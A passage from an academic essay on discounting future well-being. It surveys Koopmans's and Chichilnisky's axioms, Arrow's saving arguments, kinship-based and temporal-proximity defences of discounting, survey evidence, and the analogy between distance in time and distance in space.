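Here u measures the contribution of each generation's consumption or well-being, and β is the discount factor for one period, 1/(1+δ). Independence lets us add up the contributions, and stationarity makes each generation's weight the same multiple of the previous generation's weight. If β were 1 or more, an endless series of equal contributions would have no finite total. The other conditions rule that out, so δ must be positive.

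The theorem does not favour any particular rate. A δ of one part in a billion, which leaves well-being a thousand years away with almost all its weight, satisfies the axioms as well as 3% does. Someone who relies on Koopmans alone therefore has no reason to prefer the rates that governments use.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that Koopmans applied his axioms to all consumption plans, which implied a limit he had not foreseen on how high or low utility can go. They removed the limit by considering only plans whose discounted total is finite. They also required that each plan be exactly as good as some constant plan, and that a sufficiently remote future make little difference to preferences.

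### Arrow's investment

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow called Koopmans's work a "crushing answer" to the case for treating all generations equally. In his illustration, every generation lives on the same fixed supply of perishable goods, so nobody can save. Then the first generation alone gets a chance to invest. For each unit it gives up, every later generation, forever, will receive a small extra amount, a.

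If the discount rate δ is zero, the first generation's loss is finite but infinitely many generations gain, so the sacrifice makes the total better however small each generation's gain, a, is. Whatever the first generation has already given up, short of its whole income, giving up a little more would be better still. If δ is positive, the endless gains are worth only a/δ for each unit given up, at least while everyone consumes about the same. If a is one-thousandth of a unit and δ is 1% per generation, the gains count for a tenth of the loss, and the first generation should keep its goods.

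Arrow thought it unacceptable to demand nearly everything from one generation. He considered the objection that the case is artificial, since an investment that is possible today should also be possible later. He replied that a suitable ranking should work for any physically possible set of options. Economists call this his strong argument, to distinguish it from the one Arrow himself called the weak argument, which concerns excessive saving in more ordinary economies.

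The extreme demand depends not only on equal treatment but also on Arrow's adding up of well-being across generations, which lets enough tiny gains outweigh any finite loss. A planner who ranked futures by their worst-off generation would also ignore dates, but would refuse the sacrifice because it would make the first generation the worst off. That rule has serious faults, because it gives no credit for helping anyone but the worst-off generation. But it shows that someone who finds Arrow's conclusion intolerable could reject the adding and keep equal treatment. They could also accept that the sacrifice would make the world better but deny that the first generation owes it. And the gains are endless only if humanity is certain never to end, so a chance of extinction can make the expected total finite without any pure discounting.

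### From a clash of axioms to a discount rate

A discounter who appeals to these theorems has to show that finite anonymity is the right requirement to abandon. Abandoning any of the others also has drawbacks, but some are minor.

We can rank many endless futures without discounting by counting x as at least as good as y whenever total well-being up to some date is at least as large in x and nobody after that date is worse off in x. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, can be stated explicitly, and compares any two futures that differ for only finitely many generations. In Parfit's waste-store case, it ranks a million deaths as worse than one, as long as the two futures are alike once the later deaths have happened. The ranking is incomplete, because it can't compare pairs such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, where each future goes on being better for some generations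 and worse for others. A discounted sum favours the one that starts with a 1. But a person who thinks dates are irrelevant may well doubt that either is better, and Lauwers regards such gaps as a consequence of an unbiased position.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it sounds, even when the distance between two streams is measured by the largest gap in any generation. A planner who adds up well-being without discounting prefers the stream 1, 2, 2, 2, … to a constant level of 1.999, or any other constant level below 2, because the endless small gains outweigh the first generation's loss. But a constant level of 2 is better than the stream, by strong Pareto. Her verdict therefore flips at 2, and no constant level is exactly as good as the stream, although Bleichrodt and colleagues require that there be one. (At a δ of 1% per generation, it would be about 1.99.) The flip isn't obviously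 a mistake. Raising the constant level from 1.999 to 2 makes a tiny difference to each generation, but it helps infinitely many of them, and someone who counts them all has no reason to consider the change tiny.

A numerical scale is useful, but a ranking doesn't require one. Suppose a doctor always chooses the treatment with the better chance of survival and considers comfort only to break ties. If both can vary continuously, no assignment of a single number to each treatment can represent her ranking, yet she can still rank any two treatments. An economist who wants to multiply the value of each future by its probability does need numbers, and for many purposes that may be a good reason to use them. But that reason concerns method and doesn't show that later lives have less value.

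Abandoning finite anonymity wouldn't by itself lead to a constant discount rate either. Someone could give extra weight to the first three generations and equal weight to all the rest. A defender of constant discounting needs stationarity and independence to rule this out, and both are open to dispute.

Stationarity conflicts with a slightly stronger form of equal treatment, though it sounds like a demand for consistency as time passes. Suppose a stream remains equally good when we rearrange finitely many generations, and also when we swap the two members of every successive pair. Then 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and both are as good as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, in which only the first pair has been swapped. Since 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both begin with 0, stationarity lets us delete that 0 from each, so 1, 0, 1, 0, … is as good as 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But 1, 1, 0,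 1, 0, 1, … is 0, 1, 0, 1, … with the first generation raised from 0 to 1, so by strong Pareto it must be better than 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and therefore better than 1, 0, 1, 0, …. This contradiction gives a person who thinks the order of generations is irrelevant some reason to reject stationarity.

Lauwers illustrates independence with an example from the economist Geir Asheim. Suppose all generations after the second have a well-being of 1, and we can give the first two either 0 and 0.75 or 0.25 each. Someone might choose 0 and 0.75 for the larger total. If all later generations had only 0.25, that choice would leave the first generation with nothing and make the second the richest in history. The same person might then prefer the equal division. Independence rules out this change of preference. Koopmans did not consider the axiom realistic and used it to simplify the analysis.

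### What Koopmans thought he had proved

Arrow applied the theorem to justice between generations, but Koopmans began with the preferences of a consumer. In 1960 he was investigating Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer their satisfactions early, and wanted an exact definition of what Irving Fisher had called impatience. He said he used an endless future to avoid the complications of a consumer's ageing and limited lifespan. A person who values her own later consumption less treats nobody else unfairly. The same mathematics applies when each period is a new generation, as Arrow recognised, but axioms that suit a consumer's tastes need a separate defence as principles of fairness.

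In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans extended the theorem from consumers to economic growth over many generations. He expressed an ethical preference for neutrality and described the theorem as a technical difficulty, for which Ramsey had already found "a way out". Ramsey considered only paths that approach an ideal state quickly enough for a neutral measure to exist, and excluded the others as clearly inferior. For a growing population, Koopmans replaced the ideal state with the path that keeps consumption per head at its highest sustainable level. This let him compare growth paths without giving any generation less weight because it came later.

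The device worked only while Koopmans counted each generation's average well-being once, whatever its size. If population grows by 1% a year forever and every person counts equally, the weight on average well-being also grows by 1% a year. Koopmans found that no path is then best unless a positive discount rate offsets this growth. He took this to suggest that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Ten years later, in his Nobel lecture, he was more at ease with discounting. He called it perhaps "a pity, but not a sin" that discounting denied distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption because the present would have to give up too much.

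So his original subject gives little support to Arrow's use of the theorem. His later work gives more, but his argument there for discounting people's well-being depends on a population that grows without limit.

### The dictatorship of the present

The mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects to how discounted sums treat the long run. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, takes as axioms that neither the present nor the future may be a dictator. The present is a dictator if, whenever stream x is better than stream y, there is a date after which we could replace everything in both streams, within fixed limits, without changing their ranking. Any discounted sum has this property, because the combined weight of all generations after a sufficiently late date is too small to change the ranking. The future is a dictator if only the distant part of each stream ever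 affects the ranking.

Lauwers illustrates the problem with a forest. If every generation cuts at a moderate rate, the forest survives and each generation has a well-being of 0.25 forever. The first n generations can instead hold back and have 0.1 each, the next n can cut everything and have 1 each, and everyone after that has 0. On a scale where a constant stream is worth its constant level, destroying the forest has a discounted value of about 0.30 with the best choice of n, which is higher than 0.25. At a discount rate of 1% per generation, that plan destroys the forest after about 160 generations. Reducing the rate to 0.1% only delays the destruction to about 1,600 generations.

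Chichilnisky's alternative adds a separate term for the long run:

C(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + … + φ(x)

The weights λₜ are positive and have a finite total, and φ(x) stays the same if we change the well-being of any finite number of generations. She proved that, given continuity and independence, every complete ranking that satisfies her two axioms has this form. When well-being eventually settles at some level, φ can be a multiple of that level. Suppose a share θ of the total weight goes to the long run and the rest to the discounted value. The sustainable forest is still worth 0.25, while the best plan for destroying it is worth (1 − θ) × 0.3025, because its long-run level is zero. If θ is more than about 17%, the sustainable forest ranks higher, whatever the discount rate in the first part.

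For streams that never settle down, φ has the same defect as Svensson's ranking, in that it exists but nobody can describe it explicitly. Lauwers suggests considering only streams with a well-defined limit, or replacing φ with a simpler measure of how low well-being goes in the long run. With either change, the criterion is still not neutral, because the weights λₜ can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Exchanging the first generation's well-being with that of a much later one therefore still changes the result. Chichilnisky's criterion protects the long run as a whole but may give very little weight to a particular generation a thousand years away.

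Her criterion can also favor endless delay. Suppose any one generation can make Arrow's investment, giving up one unit so that every later generation receives an extra thousandth of a unit. At a discount rate of 1% per generation, the discounted part of the criterion values the gains at only a tenth of the unit given up, so waiting another generation makes the discounted net loss smaller. The long-run part adds the same value whichever generation invests, but adds nothing if none does. Each postponement is therefore an improvement, but never investing is worse than investing late enough, so there is no best date to invest.

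In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden satisfy Chichilnisky's key axioms differently, by giving up part of Koopmans's independence. In a version that Lauwers describes, a generation gets no weight if it is better off than the future after it, and the usual discounting applies if it is worse off. Under this rule, the plan to destroy the forest is worth no more than a future of zeros, because every generation that benefits is better off than what comes after. This weakens the Pareto principle, since making such a generation happier no longer counts as an improvement, even when nobody loses.

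## The case that we owe less to people further in the future

Koopmans's axioms are about how to rank whole futures. Someone can reject them, accept that a later life is worth as much as an earlier one, and still hold that the present generation may discount later lives when deciding what it owes. Much of this view's appeal comes from how much people would have to save without the discount.

### What a zero rate demands

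Arrow's perpetual investment, which only the first generation could make, was an extreme case. In his weaker argument, every generation can invest. Each unit of capital produces α units of output a year, and people consume part of the output and add the rest to the capital. If δ is zero, a planner should shift consumption into the future until the consumption discount rate, ηg, equals the return on capital, α. Consumption then grows at α/η a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so people must save α/η of the α that each unit of capital produces, or 1/η of their output.

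Arrow thought that η was at most 1.5, which without discounting would require people to save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", concluded that δ must be positive, and tentatively suggested about 1%. In his own model, however, a rate that low still requires heavy saving. With a positive δ, the share of income to be saved is (1 − δ/α)/η, where α is the return on capital. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, a δ of 1% lowers the share from 67% to 53%, and it takes a δ of 3.5% to lower it to 20%. An η of 4 would lower it to 25% with no discounting. Technical progress can also reduce the saving required, because it makes later people richer even if we save less.

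Arrow wanted to keep the principle that a disinterested spectator would treat all generations alike. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he argued that people need not always comply with it fully, because they also have obligations to themselves. Each generation may therefore count its own well-being in full and give later generations a smaller weight. In the simplest version, all later generations get the same weight, so it drops once instead of falling every year. A generation would then have no reason to favour its grandchildren over people born three thousand years later.

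Arrow recovered a steady rate by treating saving as a game between generations, since none of them controls what its successors do with their inheritance. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed this game in 1968. Suppose that invested wealth doubles over a generation, that η is 2, and that each generation gives every later one half the weight it gives itself. In equilibrium, each generation invests about 64% of its wealth for the next, whereas a planner with equal concern for all generations would invest about 71%. An observer who knew only the 64% figure would infer that well-being was being discounted by 18% per generation, although no generation applies that rate.

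Arrow thought this gave a positive δ a foundation. It does explain why a society might behave as if it discounted at a steady rate, but it is weaker as a justification, because every generation in the example wishes all its successors would invest 71%.

### Discounting for kinship

Arrow's simplest version gives no reason to prefer nearer descendants to remote ones. Mogensen finds one in family ties. The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and most people think we may or even must give them special weight. Grandchildren have a somewhat weaker claim, great-grandchildren a weaker one still, and so on. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship, where "kinship" means whatever relationship justifies family members in favouring one another, whether or not it is genetic. The claim weakens as the relationship becomes more remote, and time is only a proxy for that remoteness.

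Parfit had discussed the idea in less than a page. He accepted that people may favour their kin, but denied that this could support a standard discount rate, for two reasons.

Parfit thought that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. On his view, a parent may buy their child a present instead of helping a stranger, but a government may not discount deaths from its own radioactive waste because the victims are distant strangers. Mogensen replies that relationships clearly matter to the ethics of harm. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. He adds that a large policy changes who will be born. After a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it, and on some accounts a policy cannot harm people who would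 otherwise never have lived. Mogensen concludes that the idea of inflicting harm is hard to apply to these people, but he doesn't infer that their suffering is unimportant.

The trolley case shows that people have extra reason not to harm their kin. It doesn't show that they may harm strangers for their kin's benefit, and hardly anyone thinks a mother may kill a stranger to get her son an organ. But when the present generation gains from a policy that kills people later, discounting those deaths requires a permission of this kind. Parfit's objection therefore keeps much of its force against discounting grave harms that we cause, unless the point about identity defeats it.

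Parfit's other objection was to the shape of the discount. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. As this extra concern fades over the generations, the ordinary concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. If a child counts 500 times as much as a stranger, a descendant's weight should never fall below 1/500 of the child's, but a constant δ eventually takes it below any positive fraction.

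Mogensen accepts this limit and uses it to test particular rates. At 1.5% a year, well-being 500 years away has a weight of 1/1,710. Anyone who gave descendants so little weight would also have to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which he finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should probably never fall below about 1/500, leaving aside the chance of extinction. So δ has to decline towards zero, and Parfit was right that kinship cannot justify a constant rate, but Mogensen replies that a society need not use one.

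Kinship also seems to cover too few people. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg asked whether rich countries should cut emissions, which would mostly help people in poor countries later, or pay for clean water and schools in those countries now. Most citizens of rich countries have no family ties to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier one, and their δ for this choice should be zero. Since each person has different descendants, there is also no single rate for everybody.

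Mogensen answers that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive, acting together. He imagines two women, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can rescue two of three drowning people if they cooperate. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither woman has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they seem to have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, humanity as a whole might have special reason to care about the next generation, which contains all its children, and less reason to care about each generation after that.

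He admits that the step from individuals to groups needs more work. Hiroko is a parent, but no group she belongs to is one, so her reason doesn't automatically apply to the group. A simpler explanation of the example is also available, that each woman agrees to help the other's child in return for help with her own. People alive today could make a similar bargain over the climate, but people born in 300 years would bear some of its burdens without having agreed to anything.

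The philosopher Alex Dietz persuaded Mogensen that the limit of 1/500 holds even if we treat humanity as one family, which would leave no living strangers to compare our descendants with. If we discovered human beings on another planet, they would be strangers, and we would owe them something. It is an accident that there are none, and that shouldn't decide how steeply we may discount our descendants.

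Even within these limits, most of the discount is optional. Mogensen thinks people must favour their closer relatives to some extent but may favour them much more, as the parent with the expensive present does. A generation that discounted less than kinship allows would usually do nothing wrong.

Three other writers base the discount on something other than family. Avner de-Shalit argues that we owe more to members of our own moral community, which extends across generations but weakens as values change. Duncan Purves considers policies that affect who will be born. The later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy, and if their lives are worth living, they have some reason to be glad of it, even if it also harmed their surroundings. Joseph Heath compares generations to governments. We make each government mainly responsible for its own territory, partly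 because it knows the place and can help there more easily, and we might divide responsibility between generations in a similar way. All three arguments use time as a proxy, so they would give no reason to discount if people in a thousand years shared our values, would have been born whatever we did, and were as easy to help as our neighbours.

### Robust Temporalism

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends a bolder view, Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time matters in itself and always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. On this view, we are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save fewer people sooner instead of more people later.

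Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. In five days, the smaller missile will destroy Town One and kill its 5,000 inhabitants. In seventy years, the larger will destroy Town Two, which will then have 6,000. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save Town One. A δ of only about 0.26% a year is enough to support that verdict, because it makes 6,000 lives in seventy years count for less than 5,000 now.

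Ramsey and Pigou would have blamed the choice of Town One on a weak imagination. Lloyd accepts that this may explain why people are impatient about their own lives, since they picture their older selves vaguely and may find them hard to identify with. But both towns are full of strangers, and if we suppose that society changes little in seventy years, their inhabitants lead very similar lives. One town should then be no harder to picture than the other, yet many people still choose Town One. Lloyd also cites a survey by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were, if anything, less inclined to discount in public policy.

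This is a good reply to Ramsey and Pigou, but people may favour Town One for other reasons. Seventy years is long enough for someone to find the missile or evacuate the town, and people may keep this in mind even when the example excludes it. Some may also be favouring people who already exist, since nearly everyone in Town One is alive today and many of Town Two's inhabitants are not yet born. A better test would put the two attacks 200 and 270 years away. If the preference for the earlier town disappeared, nearness in time would not explain the original preference.

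#### Shared regions of moral concern

Lloyd also tries to explain why nearness should matter. He defines a person's region of moral concern as the part of space and time that the laws of nature allow them to influence from where they are now. This excludes the past and places that no signal could reach in time. Nobody today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War, because it lies outside everyone's region.

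The woman in the bunker and the residents of Town One in five days' time have almost the same region. Both can affect events over the next seventy years. The residents of Town Two, at the time when the missile threatens them, can no longer affect any of those events. Lloyd infers that the woman shares a moral burden with the people of Town One that she does not share with the people of Town Two. He thinks it plausible that such a relationship creates special obligations, as friendship and common nationality do, and that it grows weaker as the overlap shrinks. (He argues separately that this doesn't commit him to discounting the duty to save for distance in space.)

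Lloyd has no definition of how much two regions overlap. If the future is endless, both overlaps are infinite. If it lasts a billion years, the seventy years that the woman shares only with Town One make up less than a ten-millionth of it. Measured as a share of the total, this difference is far too small to make her duty to each resident of Town One more than 20% stronger, which Lloyd needs to outweigh the extra thousand people in Town Two. Some other measure might give a larger difference, but he would have to say what it is and why it matters morally.

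Sharing a region also seems unlikely to create much of a bond. Mogensen considered whether living through the same period of history could justify partiality, as fighting in the same war might, and concluded that any such tie must be very weak. People who live through the same events at least share experiences, whereas two people can share almost all of Lloyd's region and have nothing in common except the ability to influence the same future.

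The argument also applies only to moral agents. Lloyd accepts that nearness does not strengthen our duties to beings who have no duties themselves, presumably including newborn babies as well as animals. If the two missiles threatened maternity wards, shared regions would give the woman no extra reason to save the babies who would be in danger sooner. Anyone who would still give those babies priority needs a different explanation, which might also account for the original case.

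### What surveys find

Lloyd relies partly on common intuitions, so it matters how common they are. The best-known evidence comes from a survey of 401 people by the psychologist Shane Frederick, published in 2003. Both opponents and supporters of discounting cite it.

When Frederick asked respondents to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. In another question, 80% chose saving 100 lives in each of three successive generations over saving 300 in the present generation. Simon Caney takes both results as evidence that people favour discounting less strongly than many assume.

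Lloyd points to other survey answers. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which corresponds to a constant discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Respondents also chose between two programmes. The first would save 55 people now and 105 in 25 years, and the second would save 100 now and 50 in 25 years. 54% preferred the second, although it would save ten fewer lives and divide them no more equally between the two dates.

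According to Lloyd, these answers are consistent. Calling two deaths equally bad is a judgement about value, and someone who makes it can still believe we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. The choice between generations may show only that respondents cared about fairness as well as nearness. This reading is reasonable, but the survey cannot confirm it. Frederick gave different versions to different people, so the 64% may not be the people who discounted future lives in other versions. He also warned that asking how many later lives equal 100 present ones may lead respondents to think that later lives ought to count for less.

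Other surveys have also had mixed results. Cropper, Aydede and Portney's *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), a survey of 3,000 households, found that people gave less importance to saving lives in the future. Arrow noticed that the respondents treated lives 100 and 200 years away almost alike, which fits his own proposal better than a constant δ. But Graham and colleagues' *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?* (2017), a British survey of nearly 10,000 people, found that most chose policies whose benefits to their children's and grandchildren's generations were equal to or greater than their own generation's.

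The wording probably accounts for some of the difference. In The Conversation article *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations*, members of the British team wrote that a question about benefits in 25 or 50 years mixes two issues. Respondents may want a benefit early in their own lives and still be willing to give up something for their grandchildren. A question about generations separates these issues, though it may also prompt people to think about fair shares.

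In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of distance in time from that of uncertainty, using six studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first, 246 participants chose between certainly saving one person today and possibly saving ten people in 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. The chance of success ranged from 0% to 100%. Anyone who compared only the expected number of lives saved would choose the ten once the chance passed 10%. Participants became more willing to choose the ten as the chance rose, but they required a higher chance the further away the ten people were. Later experiments in the series suggested that doubt about success reduces concern for future people, rather than being invented to excuse a lack of concern.

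Both uncertainty and distance therefore seem to matter, although it is hard to know whether anyone believes a promise of certainty about the year 100,000. Behaviour outside surveys is also hard to interpret. In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) point out that slow progress on climate change might reflect doubts about whether the policies work rather than indifference to the people they would help.

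Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked about 500 Americans how much moral concern they had for each of the next fifty generations. On average, concern reached zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years, but the answers varied widely. In related research, about a fifth of Americans showed very high concern that did not decline with distance. The average answer was only 16 when people were asked how many generations the government should consider in making laws.

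In a small set of interviews described in *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people said that 100 years felt closer than 500 because they could imagine their grandchildren being alive, but that 500 years felt no different from 5,000. Too few people were interviewed to support a general conclusion, but their answers resemble the kind of discount that Lloyd needs, in which the weight given to future people falls at first and then stays level.

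### A weight that levels off

Lloyd rejects constant discounting because it would eventually give one life today more weight than a billion later ones. He thinks the weight of later lives must level off above zero. On his theory, a special obligation adds to a general duty to save people from harm, and the general duty remains when the special one has faded. Mogensen arrives at a minimum weight by the same reasoning.

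A declining rate can also be high for the next few years without making the next century unimportant. Suppose a health service could buy a patented drug today, or wait ten years for the patent to expire and save more lives with the same money. James Wilson calculated that preferring to buy now would typically require a δ of at least 3%, at which a benefit in 100 years counts for less than 5% of one today. He thought this implausible. Lloyd replies that the service could use 3% for the first decade and a much lower rate after that.

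The drawback of discounting future lives only down to a fixed minimum is time inconsistency, which means a person's ranking of two future options can reverse merely because time has passed. Suppose the weight on a life is 0.1 plus an extra 0.9 that halves every twenty years. A life today has a weight of 1, a life twenty years away 0.55, and an extremely remote one about 0.1. A planner can save either 100 people in sixty years or 150 people in eighty years. Today the planner prefers to save the 150, whose weighted total is about 23.4, against 21.3 for the 100. Sixty years later, the totals are 82.5 for the 150 and 100 for the 100, so the planner prefers to save the smaller group.

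| When the planner compares them | 100 people in year 60 | 150 people in year 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| After 20 years | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| After 60 years | 100 | 82.5 |

Today the planner should choose the 150, but after about seventeen years the duty to the 100 becomes stronger than the duty to the 150, even though nobody has learned anything new and the number of lives at stake is the same. This could not happen under a constant δ, because a twenty-year delay would always reduce the weight by the same proportion.

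The planner can foresee the reversal and has a reason to prevent it, for instance by locking the money in a fund until year 80. Lloyd admits it sounds odd for a morally perfect person to stop herself from doing her future duty, but he thinks ordinary special obligations can have the same result. He imagines setting up a charity to support a museum of Mesopotamia because his wife is an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. Once remarried, he would have a strong reason to spend the money on cancer research. Today he has a reason to write a charter that makes this impossible, or to promise his present wife that he will never do it.

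The example makes the structure less strange, though a new marriage changes someone's relationships much more obviously than seventeen years passing. Broome thinks predictable reversals in public policy are incompatible with rational agency. Mogensen replies that consistency is required only within a single point of view, and that a society consists of different people at different times, with different children to care for. His reply works better for generations than for the woman in the bunker, who remains the same person throughout. It also doesn't prevent waste, since one generation may spend money locking a fund and the next may spend more breaking it open.

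A minimum weight also affects the size of the total. Suppose the weight never falls below some positive number L, and every year contains at least m units of well-being, where m is also positive. The first N years are then worth at least L × m × N, which grows without limit as N does. With Mogensen's 1/500, every 500 years of an endless, unchanging future add at least as much as one undiscounted year. The total is therefore infinite, and a discount based on special obligations cannot make it finite unless the weight on remote people falls towards zero quickly enough. Remote people would then count for less than living strangers.

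The excessive demands return for the same reason. If each later generation in Arrow's first example gains a thousandth of a unit, and the weight never falls below 1/500, the weighted gains exceed the loss after at most 500,000 generations and keep growing. Mogensen acknowledges that discounting for kinship does not by itself protect the present generation from very large sacrifices. Scheffler's idea that people may sometimes decline to do what is impartially best could protect it, but the limit on sacrifice would then apply whether the people who benefit live in fifty years or in fifty thousand.

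## Discounting for distance in space, and what it shows about time

A limit on sacrifice works the same way for people far away in space. Someone who limits her charitable giving to a tenth of her income can still prefer preventing two cases of malaria in Kenya to preventing one in Spain, whichever country is nearer. Critics of discounting for time have based an argument on this indifference to distance.

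Parfit ended his paper on energy policy by comparing distance in time with distance in space. He noted that both roughly correlate with facts that matter morally. Our families often live in the same building as we do, and most of our fellow citizens live nearer to us than most foreigners. Yet nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard", and he thought a rate per year was no more justified. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had argued in 1978 that a person's location in space has no bearing on their claim to help, and then asked, in a passage that Lloyd quotes, "Why should location in time be any different?"

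The argument has two premises:

1. How far away people are in space makes no difference in itself to how much their well-being counts.
2. Time is like space in whatever respect makes the first premise true.
3. So how far away people are in time makes no difference in itself either, and δ should be zero.

At a discount rate of 1% per yard, a person a mile away would count for about one forty-millionth as much as a person standing next to you. This seems absurd partly because the rate is so steep. At 1% per thousand kilometres, someone on the far side of the world would keep 82% of a neighbour's weight. But even at this rate, a rescue service would save nine people from drowning nearby rather than ten on the far side of the world, which also seems wrong.

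Parfit's "no one" needs a small correction, because Baum wrote his doctoral dissertation on spatial discounting and has applied the idea to climate change. But he uses the term for any comparison of gains and losses in different places, which leaves open whether distance itself makes anything less valuable.

The second premise is harder to judge because there are several explanations of what is wrong with a rate per yard, and not all of them apply to a rate per year.

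### What is wrong with a rate per yard

One objection to discounting for time is that it treats people differently on arbitrary grounds. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined shooting an arrow into a distant wood, where it wounds somebody. If he should have known that someone might be there, he is guilty of gross negligence, and the distance is no excuse. He also imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. Distance in space or time does not affect how much the wound hurts or whether the victim deserved it.

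This complaint applies to time as easily as to space, but the two examples show only that distance doesn't cancel a wrong. A person who discounts at 1% a year can agree that leaving the glass was wrong and still think the cut matters only about 37% as much as the same cut today. To show that distance doesn't make a wrong less serious, Parfit needs a choice between a near victim and a far one, like the choice between the waste stores.

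Kavka looked for a feature of time that might matter. In the essay excerpts in the University of Notre Dame's guide, *Gregory Kavka “The Futurity Problem”*, he argues that we may give the wishes of the dead less weight, because most of those wishes concerned things that nobody can now change, and because the dead will not experience satisfaction or disappointment. Neither reason applies to people in the future.

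Another objection is that a spatial discount makes value depend on where the judge is. If people discount by distance from themselves, a judge in Lima will think a death in Lima is worse than a death in Lagos, while a judge in Lagos will think the opposite, and they cannot both be right. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers weights centred on the decision-maker as a way to keep the value of an infinite universe finite, and reports that people have seen spatial discounting as "a patent absurdity".

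This complaint doesn't apply to a constant δ, because generations that share it agree on the ranking, as Broome pointed out against Rawls. The spatial counterpart of such a rate is more like a preference for the north than a preference for what is near, with people counting for 1% less for every hundred kilometres further south they live. Judges in Lima and Lagos could agree on that ranking, and it would still be absurd, but only because it is arbitrary.

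In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad defends a bias of this kind about time, arguing that, other things equal, we should prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events to happen later. This bias concerns whether events are earlier or later, not how near they are to the present. Saad imagines a series of meetings with an oracle whose testimony would rationally commit the listener to certain views about time and value. The first meeting happens in circumstances very unlike ours, and the circumstances of later ones are closer to our own. The bias is less arbitrary than a preference for the north in one respect, since causes come before their effects, whereas nothing in physics distinguishes north from south in that way. But it is hard to see why the direction of causation should make the earlier of two equal pains worse.

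Discounts that fall for a while and then level off, like Lloyd's and Mogensen's, depend on when the judge is deciding, and their defenders can accept this. *B-Theory, Language and Ethics* offers a helpful comparison in defending the view that the past, present and future differ only in how they are related to a given moment. People rightly feel differently about the death of their own spouse and the death of someone else's, although the only difference is their relation to the person who died. An attitude or a duty can therefore depend on a person's position. But a widow who grieves more for her husband than for her neighbour's need not think that her husband's death was worse, so the comparison does not support a discount on value.

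Parfit objected that a discount rate per yard counts distance, when only the things that correlate with distance matter. The same objection applies to time, although those things sometimes correlate more closely with time. He conceded that our grandchildren cannot all be born before all our children, whereas a grandchild can easily live next door while a child lives abroad. Years are therefore a better rule of thumb for kinship than miles, but kinship would still be what matters.

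### Whether nearness strengthens the duty to help

Some philosophers reject the first premise. The dispute began with an example from Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, we ought also to save a child ten thousand miles away. Frances Kamm replied with two cases, which *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* compares. In both, you are in a foreign country where many children are drowning in a pond. Only you know about them, and you can save one by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that triggers a rescue. In the first case you are walking past the pond, and in the second the pond is in a distant part of the country. Many people feel a stronger obligation in the first case, and Kamm thinks nearness explains why.

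Kamm also tentatively suggests a rationale. Morality allows people to give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. Someone who uses this permission is living from her own perspective, and that may give her a duty to take care of what is associated with her, such as the area near her or her means.

In 2013, the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested Kamm's cases. They found that people may feel slightly more obliged to help in the near case, but only because they learn of the suffering more directly. When people learned of it equally directly, distance made no difference to their answers. This removes much of Kamm's evidence but does not refute her, since nearness might matter even if most people do not respond to it. It also weakens the common argument that our intuitions about charity must be unreliable because distance sways them. A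 similar experiment on time would be worth running, because people usually learn of next week's dangers far more directly than of dangers in 2300.

Kamm may be right, but her claim is about helping people. Hartford (2021) notes in *Fellow Strangers* that duties not to harm strangers are much less controversial, whatever the distance, so Parfit's archer would be no less guilty. Kamm also distinguishes the claim that some kind of nearness matters from the claim that every difference in distance matters, and only the second could justify a discount rate per yard. Her rationale also wouldn't clearly favour people who live sooner. If we have special duties to people near our means, and we build a waste store to last ten thousand years, some of our means will be near people who live ten thousand years from now.

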